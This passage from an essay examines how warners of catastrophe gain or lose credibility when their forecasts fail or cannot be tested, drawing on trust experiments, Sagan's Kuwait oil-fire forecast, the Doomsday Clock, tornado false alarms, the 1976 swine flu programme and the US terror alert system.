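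De Witte (2019), in *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, reports that giving both a best and a worst case raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with giving a single estimate. Adding the remark about unpredictable surges turned this gain into a loss of 4.9 points. Giving only a worst case, as people who warn of catastrophe often do, did not raise trust.

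Work on official statistics provides similar but weaker evidence. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people trusted a figure less when they were simply told it was uncertain than when they were given a numerical range. The bare statement reduced trust in the people who published the figure in only one of the two studies. Vagueness therefore seems to reduce trust modestly, including trust in some warners who are vague because they cannot put a limit on the harm. Howe's respondents judged the scientists right after reading the message, so her survey cannot show whether a clear range would still help if the sea later rose by an amount outside it.

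### Credit for admitting a mistake

A warner whose prediction fails the test she set can still admit it. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues studied a public authority that had to reverse itself. Their 800 participants read a fictitious announcement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle, which later evidence overturned. The authority kept more trust if it had said at the outset that the finding was uncertain. A disconfirmation criterion would likewise be stated before any reversal.

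Lande-Brenner and Mayo (2025), in *Changing Minds, Gaining Trust*, found that people trust someone who revises a view in response to contrary information more than someone who sticks to it, particularly when the information is objective. The source is a conference poster, and its abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect.

The finding suggests that once the water has stayed clear, the engineer does better to lower her estimate in public than to explain the result away. With the invented payoffs, naming a test in the first place would be worthwhile only if the credit she got for lowering her estimate cancelled about nine-tenths of the penalty for a miss. Neither study suggests an effect that large.

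People may also react worse to a withdrawn warning than to a withdrawn reassurance. When the health authority withdrew its reassurance, it told people about a danger they would want to know about. If the engineer withdraws her warning, she tells the owner that he may have emptied a reservoir for nothing.

### Audiences that have already taken sides

The participants in these experiments had no reason to want the adviser to be right or wrong. In *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (2015), Friesen, Campbell and Kay studied people who did care, using four experiments on religion and politics with 575 participants.

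In the first experiment, 103 American adults read about an invented physicist who said either that science would never be able to test whether God exists or that it might one day. Highly religious participants who read that no test was possible reported stronger convictions than those who read that one might be. In the second experiment, the researchers told people that they could look up President Obama's record on issues such as job creation at any time. Obama's opponents then criticised him less harshly, and his supporters praised him a little less, according to Friesen.

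The other two experiments looked at people whose beliefs were challenged. Religious students who read that the discovery of the Higgs boson undermined belief in God gave more weight to untestable reasons, such as that a moral life is impossible without God. Patheos' *Why are unfalsifiable beliefs so attractive?* (2014) notes that people under challenge may just fall back on their core beliefs, which in religion happen to be untestable. The researchers also acknowledged this simpler explanation. But after reading a passage unfavourable to their position, people on both sides of the argument over same-sex marriage were also more inclined to call the issue a matter of moral opinion than one of fact.

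If the same holds for warnings, a warner who names a test may make her strongest supporters less certain, since it is harder to be completely sure of a belief that could be proved false next June. Her critics may also become less hostile, as Obama's did at the prospect of a check. Both are guesses, because Friesen and his colleagues measured how strongly people held their own beliefs and did not ask whom they trusted. Unlike a belief in God, a warning about a dam need not be part of anybody's identity, though it can become so once people have campaigned on it for years.

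Research on warnings about AI has hardly begun to address how audiences judge vague, precise and failed warnings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard who attended a March 2026 event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

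The survey shows that a warning can greatly change newcomers' views in one evening. However, the attendees had chosen to come and were already far more worried than the general public. They also all attended the same event, so their answers cannot show whether they would have believed the speakers more or less if the speakers had said what would prove them wrong. The survey questions were about the risk, not the speakers' credibility.

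Time is the hardest thing to reproduce in a laboratory. Jenkins and colleagues told participants that two years had passed since the eruption, when they had only moved to the next screen. In the experiments on advisers and forecasters, the researchers also announced every outcome, which left no room for dispute. Nobody argued over whether the lava had really travelled 3.5 kilometres or had a business to protect by denying it.

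When someone warns of a catastrophe for thirty years, opponents can quote a failed prediction in every later argument, so the penalty could be far larger than the 1.15 points that a confident adviser lost over five photographs. The public could also forget the prediction in that time, or grow tired of a warner who has never made one.

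## What happened to warners who gave dates and to those who did not

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed forecasts of environmental collapse that gave dates. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), they collected 79 predictions of a climate-caused apocalypse, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates for 48 of them had passed, and none of those 48 had come true. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date.

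The biologist Paul Ehrlich has predicted environmental collapse since 1970, with what he called "near certainty". The then Prince Charles warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted by a certain date, and he set a new date when that one passed. His warning is harder to judge than Ehrlich's because, if the date was the last chance to act rather than the day of the collapse, its passing doesn't show that he was wrong. But in that case, either people had acted in time or the collapse could no longer be prevented, and neither fits well with a new deadline.

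None out of 48 is a poor record, but it is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks. All 48 predictions concern the same planet, so they are not separate tests. Only 11 of the 79 predictions date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the expired ones are more recent and allowed about twenty years at most. The 31 with later dates are still open. Rode and Fischbeck also point out that any collection of apocalyptic predictions will contain mostly failures, because nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone. That applies to forecasts of human extinction, but not to forecasts of ecosystem collapse, which plenty of people would survive and could record.

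The average time between a prediction and the predicted catastrophe hardly changed over the half-century, from 22 years in predictions made before 2000 to 21 years in later ones. A forecaster who picks a date that far off runs little risk of embarrassment for most of their career.

Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their predictions, while other forecasters did so in fewer than half of theirs. But web searches returned fewer results for predictions that included uncertainty, so the public is more likely to come across those that left it out. Rode and Fischbeck conclude that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science.

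They also argue that repeated failures can undermine trust in climate science as a whole. They infer this from the fable of the boy who cried wolf, since their data were counts of forecasts and search results. They advise forecasters to "think small" by making regular, short-term predictions about many climate variables, so that people can see how accurate they are. That would help with only part of the problem. As Fischbeck says, the weak step is usually predicting how a climate event, such as a rise in sea level, will affect people, who may build defences or move. Someone could predict sea level correctly for twenty years without showing any skill at predicting the collapse of a society.

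### Carl Sagan and the Kuwait oil fires

After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq threatened to set fire to Kuwait's 363 working oil wells. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco had helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, which holds that smoke from a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill much of the Earth. They applied similar methods to Kuwait.

In *Soot clouds over Islam*, Sagan and Turco (1991) explained that soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot higher, a process called self-lofting. Higher smoke travels further before rain removes it. An expert team needed between one and several weeks to cap a burning well, and very few such teams existed. They wrote that the fires might therefore burn through the spring and summer growing season, and that smoke could then cover South Asia and perhaps 20 to 40%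 of the Northern Hemisphere. One night of frost would be enough to destroy the Asian rice crop.

Sagan and Turco used many qualifications in the article, such as "might well" and "in some circumstances". They also appealed to the military principle that planners should consider even remote dangers if the consequences are serious enough. This principle is the cost-loss rule stated in words, so they could have put the chance of a ruined harvest at 10% and still asked Iraq's planners to reconsider.

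Sagan sounded much surer on television. He spoke for about two minutes on ABC's *Nightline* on 22 January 1991, the day the first wells were set alight (Discover, 1992). He said he and his colleagues expected effects "very similar" to those of the Indonesian volcano Tambora, whose 1815 eruption led to a year without a summer and to crop failures in North America and Europe. This seemed to be "in the cards" for South Asia, he said. Yet Turco's calculations gave only a thin layer of smoke over the hemisphere, which he said nobody would notice. Turco later complained that on television the contingencies drop out and "you get saddled with one prediction, and it's hard to back out."

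Iraq burned the wells anyway, so the forecast could be tested. In *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, Hobbs and Radke reported measurements from two research aircraft that flew through the smoke between 16 May and 12 June 1991. The fires were consuming about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day. The smoke did darken parts of the Gulf, where it absorbed 75 to 80% of the sun's radiation. But the aircraft never found smoke above about 6 kilometres, well below the stratosphere, which begins there at about 13 kilometres.

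Several of the forecast's assumptions had been wrong. The oil burned fairly efficiently and gave off about a twentieth as much soot as some worst-case predictions had assumed. The smoke was also paler than expected, partly because some wells threw up salt water along with the oil. The smoke did rise as sunlight heated it, but not very high. Because cloud droplets formed easily on the particles, rain probably washed them out within days. Hobbs and Radke concluded that the global effects were probably insignificant.

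Sagan's forecast lacked most parts of a full disconfirmation criterion. He named no temperature threshold and no one to judge the result, and he did not say what he would conclude if the harvests survived. Everyone could still see that the forecast had failed, because the outcome was so far from a year without a summer. These omissions would have mattered more if the result had been close.

A stubborn warner could have cited several events as the predicted disruption of Asia's weather. Bahrain had its coldest May on record, and rainfall in part of India was 60% below normal. In late April, a cyclone killed 140,000 people in Bangladesh. A simulation by Thomas Sullivan of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, showed smoke over the country at about that time, and Sullivan thought a link was worth investigating.

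In *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan listed his forecast about the smoke from Kuwait among his own mistakes. He wrote that "Asia was spared" and that he had not stressed enough how uncertain the calculations were. The other four mistakes on the list concerned Venus, Mars and Saturn's moon Titan. He excused those because he had been guessing about distant worlds from a few clues, but he offered no such excuse for Kuwait. He remembered saying that the smoke "might" disrupt agriculture, which is closer to the article than to the broadcast.

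### What critics did with the failure

In July 1992 the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* said that Sagan had "got burned", but pointed out that the result did not prove the theory of nuclear winter wrong. Fred Singer, who had argued against Sagan on *Nightline*, was less careful about the difference. Writing for the Independent Institute, he mentioned the short life of the Kuwait smoke while dismissing nuclear winter as "politics disguised as science". American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018) was still retelling the story 27 years after the broadcast, with Sagan's admission now part of it.

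The lack of cooling from the Kuwait fires is at least weak evidence against nuclear winter. Turco said that the comparison was irrelevant because the fires produced less than 1% of the smoke of a full-scale nuclear war, but according to the Dallas Morning News, Sagan had written before the fires that they could demonstrate the theory.

Hobbs and Radke compared the Kuwait fires with the latest calculations of nuclear winter, which assumed that between 3 and 10% of burning petroleum would turn into soot. In the combined smoke from Kuwait, the figure was 0.3 to 0.6%. Most oil fires in a nuclear war would probably be more like burning pools of oil than burning wells, and two such pools in Kuwait gave 1.6 and 2.8%. So the assumed soot emissions may have been too high, but the fires did not refute the rest of the theory. If Sagan had said beforehand which of his assumptions the fires would test,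 it would have been harder for his critics to treat the whole theory as refuted.

Other scientists had made forecasts about Kuwait, and some did well. Richard Small of Pacific-Sierra Research, a Californian think tank, correctly predicted that most of the smoke would rise only two miles. British and German teams predicted local cooling and no effect on the monsoon. According to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, Michael MacCracken of Livermore expected at worst a cloud about as dirty as the air at Los Angeles airport on a bad day.

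Singer also misjudged the height of the smoke. He had said it would reach about 3,000 feet, but it generally reached 10,000 and sometimes 20,000. Nobody seems to hold this against him, because he was right that the smoke would not cause a global disaster. Sagan's mistake about the height became famous because he had warned of a resulting famine.

### A forecast with an "unless" in it

In 2008 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, set up by the US Congress, warned in *World at Risk* that unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency, terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission thought they were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

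Critics objected at once. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* noted that hundreds of news reports had led with the prediction, although in over 100 pages the commission explained the figure only by saying that it had talked to many experts. The Arms Control Association reported that Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, also criticised the prediction.

By the end of 2013 no terrorist had set off a nuclear weapon or killed large numbers of people with a biological one. Even if the commission's forecast had been unconditional, this would be only modest evidence against it, because a forecaster who says "more likely than not" loses rather little credibility when nothing happens. Suppose an observer starts out undecided between the commission, which puts the chance of an attack within five years at 50%, and a sceptic who puts it at 5%. The chance of five years without an attack is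 50% if the commission is right and 95% if the sceptic is, so the observer's confidence in the commission should drop from 50% to about 34%. If the commission had said 90%, it should have dropped to about 10%.

The condition makes the forecast much harder to score because the sentence does not define decisive action. The forecast failed if governments did not act decisively, but the commission made no prediction about what would follow if they did. A defender of the forecast could therefore claim that whatever governments did between 2008 and 2013 had worked, and nobody could refute this from the absence of attacks alone.

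The claim could also be true. As with the dam whose owner lowers the water, no catastrophe follows whether the warning worked or was mistaken. The commission could have reduced this difficulty by giving two probabilities, say 60% if governments ignored its main recommendations and 30% if they carried them out, and by naming someone to decide in 2013 which case applied. The difference between the two would at least have shown how much the commission expected its advice to reduce the risk.

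It was also unclear what kind of attack would count. In the Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*, Graham Allison, another member of the commission, asked how likely a "successful terrorist nuclear or biological attack" was within five years, and answered by quoting the forecast. But the commission had written "weapon of mass destruction", which many people take to include poison gas, and had not included the word "successful". A gas attack or a botched toxin release would have started an argument about whether the commission had been right.

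News reports left out the condition, much as television had left out Turco's contingencies. The Arms Control Association's account, for example, starts quoting the forecast just after its "unless" clause. A warner who relies on a condition for protection can therefore expect many people to hear the forecast without it.

### A clock with no date

The Doomsday Clock is probably the best-known warning that gives no date. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago, created it in 1947. Midnight stands for the apocalypse. The magazine's Science and Security Board sets the hands every year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). On 27 January 2026 the board moved them from 89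 seconds to midnight to 85, the closest they have ever been. *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (UChicago News, 2026) lists the main reasons as expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation.

The seconds on the Doomsday Clock do not stand for an amount of time or a probability. There is no rule for how far to move the hands when a treaty expires, and only the board that sets them judges whether it set them well. The board does not predict a catastrophe by any date, so if none happens by next January, that will not prove it wrong.

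The best defence of the Clock is that it was never meant to predict anything. According to UChicago News, the hands move forward or back depending on whether people took steps to deal with the threats. On that reading, the Clock is a yearly judgment of governments, and readers can check parts of it, such as whether a treaty really expired. The hands can also move back in a good year, which makes the Clock more responsive to evidence than a warning that only ever becomes more severe. But "closest ever to apocalypse" describes the level of danger, and most people will understand it that way.

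Treating the Clock as a verdict also wastes a record of 79 years without reaching midnight. If the chance of catastrophe had averaged 1% a year, the probability of getting through all 79 years would be about 45%, so survival would be little evidence against that estimate. At 3% a year, the probability would be about 9%, and survival would be a good reason to think the estimate too high. This reasoning assumes that someone would survive a catastrophe to make the calculation, which might not be true of a nuclear war. If the board had published a probability each January, readers would now have some evidence about whether its judgements ran too high. Because it did not, neither critics nor supporters can list failed or successful forecasts by the Clock.

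### Tornado warnings

Single cases like Sagan's cannot show how audiences usually react to failure. Tornado warnings are better evidence, because the US National Weather Service issues them in large numbers, each for a stated area and period, and records whether a tornado touched down. About three in four are false alarms. Sheltering briefly is a minor inconvenience and a tornado can kill, so a service that followed the cost-loss rule could reasonably accept a rate like that, provided people kept taking shelter.

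In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter looked for signs that people stop heeding warnings after false alarms. They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Allowing for other differences, such as a tornado's strength, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%.

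This is a large effect, but deaths are an indirect measure of whether people took shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of each event what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. Yet a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. Residents also disagreed widely about what a false alarm is, and the Weather Service does not tell the public when one has occurred.

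It is hard to see how people could react to a rate they have not noticed. Perhaps they remember sheltering for nothing without keeping count, or copy neighbours who have stopped sheltering. Alternatively, counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects both sheltering and casualties. If so, the false alarms may do less harm than they appear to.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents had taken protective action. They surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and matched the answers to five years of county records. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Surprisingly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

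That study had less chance of finding an effect than its size suggests. Its false-alarm ratio ignores the number of warnings, so a county with two warnings and no tornado counts as 100%, the same as a county with twenty warnings and no tornado. The average ratio in the respondents' counties was about 87%, and for roughly 30% of respondents, every recorded warning in their county had been a false alarm. The data therefore included few people who lived with accurate warnings. The icy-road experiment had a similar gap.

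Meanwhile, the forecasters raised their threshold for issuing warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, by 2017 they issued fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But he and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice did about equal harm, which gives little reason to expect fewer casualties overall. A study that Lim and colleagues cite found that missed tornadoes lower trust in the Weather Service, as false alarms do.

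These findings apply only partly to people who warn of a global catastrophe. People in tornado country know that tornadoes exist, and about a quarter of the warnings they get come true. Nobody who predicts the end of civilisation has a similar record of correct warnings, so a false alarm could do more damage.

### Which failures people remember

Critics' lists of failed warnings can include only warnings that were clear enough to fail, so they don't show that people who give dates are worse judges of risk. Critics still quote Sagan's forecast, which could fail, while the *Bulletin* never gives a forecast that could. Suppose 100 people each warn of a different disaster, each disaster has a 10% chance of happening within twenty years, and half of the people give twenty years as the deadline. After twenty years, an average of 45 dated warnings will have failed. An average of 45 undated warnings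 will also have had no disaster follow them, but critics can't list those as failures, even though both groups judged risk equally well.

The record also leaves out successes, because people tend to classify a dated warning that comes true as good forecasting. People forgot Small's forecast of two miles of smoke, but they would have classified it the same way if they had remembered it.

Confidence also confounds the comparison. Forecasts that admit no uncertainty are the easiest to find, so the dated failures people remember are disproportionately overconfident. Sagan thought his mistake was sounding too sure, and in the experiment with advisers who guessed people's weights, the unconfident advisers lost little credibility when they were wrong. A warner who gives a date and a modest probability may therefore suffer much less than Ehrlich or Sagan did. Few of the famous cases can test this,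 because a forecast of "perhaps one chance in ten by 1991" would probably not have become famous.

A fair comparison would have to begin before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers could record every public warning, dated or undated, about a set of hazards in a given year, note how confident each warner was, and follow the warners' reputations for twenty years. Rode and Fischbeck's 31 open predictions would provide some of the dated warnings, but researchers would still need a matching set of undated ones.

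## Agencies that feared giving the all-clear too early

Carl Sagan could withdraw his Kuwait forecast by admitting in a book that it was wrong. A government agency that warns of a hazard usually also runs the precautions against it, so if it lowers its estimate of the risk, people will ask why the precautions continue. If officials then end them and the disaster happens, the officials will take the blame.

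The US Center for Disease Control (CDC) faced this problem in 1976 over swine flu. In 1977 Joseph Califano, the new Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out how the government had made its decisions. Their account, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), draws on files and interviews.

In January 1976, influenza broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. In February the CDC's laboratory found that he and three others had caught swine flu. Scientists believed that a virus of this kind had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Few people under 50 had antibodies to this kind of virus. Doctors eventually confirmed 13 cases at Fort Dix, and blood samples suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. But by March, nobody had found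 it spreading between people anywhere else.

### The question that got no answer

David Sencer, the CDC's director, chaired a meeting of the agency's advisory committee on immunization on 10 March. The members agreed that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should start making vaccine. Most of them put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20%, but they kept these figures to themselves until Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed them.

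A New York Times reporter at the meeting remembered Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, asking at what point the group would stop preparing to immunize everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered. Alexander thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies, but he spoke so mildly that other members barely remembered what he said.

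Alexander was asking for a trigger, something that would change the plan, rather than for evidence that would change anyone's mind about the virus. But the committee could hardly have answered him without discussing how much a quiet spring and summer should lower its estimates.

The day before, Sencer and his staff had considered storing the vaccine and rejected the idea. The vaccine took two weeks to protect people, while flu made them ill within days and could spread across the country with airline passengers. John Seal, an official at the National Institutes of Health, recalled another argument that he or a colleague had made to Sencer. If people died in a pandemic, the public would learn that officials had made the vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator", and would conclude that those officials had done nothing.

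The CDC's staff also knew they would be criticized if they immunized everyone and no pandemic came. One told Neustadt and Fineberg that people would accuse the agency of wasting money and crying wolf. The staff saw no way to avoid blame, but their job was to prevent disease, and there was still time to prevent this one.

### Why no evidence could have changed the plan

Reuel Stallones, the dean of a school of public health in Texas, later explained the committee's reasoning with a four-cell table. Neustadt and Fineberg describe the table in *Reflections*, the last chapter of their study.

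| | Pandemic | No pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Immunization programme | No avoidable harm | No avoidable harm |
| No programme | Avoidable harm | No avoidable harm |

In this table the programme is never worse than doing nothing, and it is better if a pandemic comes, so the probability of a pandemic doesn't affect the choice unless it is exactly zero. Anyone who reasons this way cannot answer Alexander's question, because only proof that no pandemic will come could count against the programme. The table is wrong because its cell for a programme without a pandemic leaves out side effects, financial cost, work on other diseases, and the agency's reputation.

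It also leaves out Alexander's alternative of making the vaccine and waiting. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death from the vaccine's worst side effect at about one in two million, so immunizing 200 million people would have killed about 100. Suppose that, in a pandemic, waiting for a second outbreak before vaccinating would have led to 1,000 more deaths. Waiting is then better if the chance of a pandemic is below about 9%. If the delay would have led to 5,000 more deaths, waiting is better only below about 2%. The members' private estimates of that chance ran from 2 to 20%, so the right decision depended on figures that nobody at the meeting discussed. Nobody knew about the side effect in March, but the members could have asked how many more people would die if vaccination were delayed.

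The doctors thought it unprofessional to put probabilities on judgments they could not call scientific, especially in front of laymen, who might misunderstand the numbers. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud that they had refused to give the president any.

Vagueness also kept the experts in agreement. Someone who expects a mild pandemic and someone who thinks a severe one is possible but unlikely can both vote to immunize, as long as nobody asks them how far the virus will spread or how many people it will kill. As Neustadt and Fineberg put it, "Details invoke disagreement." Saying what would prove a warning wrong requires such details, so a committee that wants to be unanimous has a reason to avoid doing so even if no member is worried about being proved wrong.

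The deadline also discouraged questions. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain that manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and were about to begin their annual slaughter of roosters, after which they could not have resumed production for several months. This was a good reason to order vaccine quickly, but injections could not begin before the summer. In his memo to the government, Sencer combined the decision to order vaccine with the decision to inject it, and described the choice as "go or no go" within two weeks. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, later asked why the president should have to decide twice.

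### A probability that could not fall

The warning became more definite as it moved up the government. Sencer's memo described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When David Mathews, Califano's predecessor, asked how probable this was, an official said the probability was "unknown". Mathews took this to mean it was greater than zero, which was enough to make action politically inevitable. On 15 March, five days after the committee met, he wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans that year.

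The committee had not agreed to this. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that some members had similar figures in mind for the chance that the virus would spread and the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. If so, the chance of another 1918 was one in 2,500 for a member who put each at 2%, and one in 25 for a member who put each at 20%.

On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced that the government would offer the vaccine to everyone. The virus did not reappear, even in the southern hemisphere's winter. In July, Ford asked Cooper whether any of their assumptions about the disease had changed since March. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability was still unknown. Most specialists felt that the odds were falling each week, but Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a probability given as "unknown" cannot be lowered. Ford therefore told them to go ahead.

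If Cooper had put a number on the risk of a pandemic, he would have had an estimate to revise when no other outbreak had appeared by July. Suppose he had put the chance at 10% in March, and had thought there was a 60% chance of another outbreak by July if a pandemic was coming and a 5% chance if it was not. Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 would lead to a pandemic, and 40 of those would have no other outbreak by July. Neither would 855 of the remaining 900. His estimate should then have fallen to 40 in 895, or about 4.5%. Using the figures above for a delay that leads to 1,000 deaths, storing the vaccine would have become the better choice.

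### What the programme cost the CDC

Vaccination began on 1 October. According to Sencer and Millar, the programme immunized 45 million people in ten weeks and doubled the level of immunization among those at high risk. But doctors then found that more vaccinated people than expected had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and sometimes death. Federal officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Mass immunization never resumed, and the pandemic never came. In February 1977 Califano dismissed Sencer.

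In *Reflections*, a television network's science reporter describes the CDC as almost the last federal agency that journalists regarded as above suspicion. The reporter thought the agency had lost its innocence and its influence, and would be accused of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. Neustadt and Fineberg thought people could die as a result if the CDC correctly foresaw the next disaster. They were surprised that no senior official seemed to have considered this risk beforehand, even though almost everyone had told Sencer that a pandemic was less likely than not.

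Their evidence comes mostly from people in government, medicine and the press, who remembered the programme as a fiasco. They found little sign of an effect on the general public, but admitted that nobody had good information about it. The episode shows that an agency can lose the trust of journalists and politicians by overstating a danger, but it is weaker evidence of how the public reacts to a false alarm.

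### Sencer's reply, and the trigger he could have used

In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that officials decide in advance when to re-examine any programme based on limited scientific data. Sencer objected that he and his colleagues had already done this. They had reconsidered the programme in June after the first vaccine trials, in July before the president pressed Congress for legislation, and in December, when they suspended it.

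Neustadt and Fineberg accept that he had a point, but think that the reviews in June and July needed a full public list of the program's assumptions more than they needed a place in the calendar. Sencer's March memo had a section headed "Assumptions", which included the goal of immunizing 213 million people in three months. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted much more detail, such as one dose per person, a high yield of vaccine from each egg, and no use for a stockpile. They doubted that reviewers could tell what had changed without such a list. The trials had in fact shown that one dose was not enough for children, but the officials decided to run more trials and go on with the rest of the plan. They stopped in December because of the vaccine's side effect, when there was still no swine flu to justify the risk.

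Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred officials to estimate probabilities, but doubted that doctors would agree. Their second choice was to make advisers answer Alexander's question of what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead. They suggest that in 1976 Sencer could have ordered the vaccine at once but begun vaccination only after "a trigger everyone could understand", such as a second outbreak of a stated size.

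An automatic trigger would also have helped with Sencer's worries. He distrusted the budget office, which had been trying to hold back programmes like his, and may have feared that if he asked for vaccine first and permission to use it later, he would not get the permission. The trigger would have committed the government to wait until the virus returned and to act when it did.

The plan would also have been easier to abandon before anyone had staked a reputation on it. Sencer and Millar concede that launching the programme as a presidential initiative made it harder to modify or stop. By June, state officials were arguing that their preparations had gone too far to change and would be hard to get going again if interrupted.

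### When the fear of reassurance is sound

Sencer and Millar still believe that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, though they admit that the decision to begin immunization deserves serious debate. Their best evidence comes from 1918, when influenza broke out at Fort Riley, an army post, in April but did not become widespread until late summer. An official who had declared the danger over that June would have been disastrously wrong, so a quiet June in 1976 was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

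Alexander drew the opposite lesson from the same history. After a meeting with state health officials on 2 April, he wrote Sencer a letter, which appears in *Field Trials*, another chapter of the study. He argued that there had been a long warning before the 1918 virus caused its first severe wave, so there would probably be time to start vaccinating after a second outbreak.

The underlying disagreement was about whether people could be vaccinated faster than the virus spread. The CDC's advisers concluded in June that most programmes would need two to three months, and that a pandemic strain could become widespread in less than two months. A state health commissioner who had held back told Neustadt and Fineberg that he could have vaccinated his whole state in six weeks. The programme reached only about a fifth of the population in ten weeks, which suggests Sencer was right to be sceptical.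 However, people would surely have got vaccinated faster if their neighbours had been dying of flu.

Even a well-designed trigger can allow harm before officials act. Researchers in 1978 could not measure how deadly a flu virus was before it spread, so officials who waited for proof had to wait for people to die. Neustadt and Fineberg accepted this openly: "Somewhere in the world, some people have to die." If the first clear sign of a hazard is the catastrophe itself, waiting for it would do too much harm, and officials would have to act on weaker evidence.

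The vaccine gives a second reason to worry about premature reassurance. In March the committee had considered it safe because people had used flu vaccines for years and the military had used one containing a related strain without any recorded harm. The trials included only thousands of volunteers. If a side effect kills one person in two million, a trial of 5,000 people has about one chance in 400 of including even one death from it, so a clean trial was almost no evidence that the vaccine carried no risk that rare. Sencer and Millar themselves list among the programme's lessons that some adverse reactions appear only when large numbers of people are exposed.

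The officials feared giving a premature all-clear about the virus, but gave one about the vaccine. To avoid this, they would have needed to ask Alexander's question about both hazards. To their credit, they had set up the surveillance system that found the vaccine's side effect, and they stopped the programme because of it.

### The colour-coded terrorism alert

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government needed a long-term way to warn the public of terrorism. In March 2002 it introduced a five-colour scale of risk: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The level started at yellow. Security Magazine counted 16 changes, including some for single industries or cities, but the national level never went below yellow. A Congressional Research Service report found the same.

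Officials raised the alert for the whole country from yellow to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, and lowered it again each time within 10 to 30 days. Four times, one of their stated reasons was that a date had passed: the anniversary of the 2001 attacks, the end of a Muslim religious period, the Memorial Day holiday, and the end of the winter holiday season. Orange was also expensive for police forces and companies, which gave officials another reason to lower it quickly. Yellow was not tied to any date or plot, so no particular day gave them a reason to lower the alert further.

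The alert for commercial aviation stayed at orange much longer. Officials raised it in August 2006 because of a plot against flights from Britain, and it was still orange three years later, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). Harold Schaitberger, a council member, said that keeping the alert at orange permanently undermined its importance.

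The council was discussing a review by a task force that the government had appointed that summer. The task force concluded that the level went up more easily than it came down and that "the escalators need to run both ways", according to a summary reproduced on the website Security Debrief. It called it "institutionally difficult" for the department to lower a level but didn't explain why. The reason may be the one Seal gave in 1976. An official who lowered the alert to blue would be blamed if terrorists attacked the following week, but nobody gets blamed for leaving it at yellow for another month.

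The task force proposed that any raised alert should return to "guarded" within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. William Webster, one of its chairmen, said that those who wanted to keep an alert in force would have to justify it. This rule would have shortened three of the five national orange alerts by a total of 24 days. It would mainly have affected the yellow alert, which had lasted more than seven years, and aviation's orange alert, which had lasted three. It might also have made lowering an alert less risky for officials, since they would only have been following a rule.

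The task force also wanted the government to tell the public after each alert what had happened to the threat. That would have helped people judge past warnings in a way that an expiry date alone could not.

### Expiry dates that officials can renew

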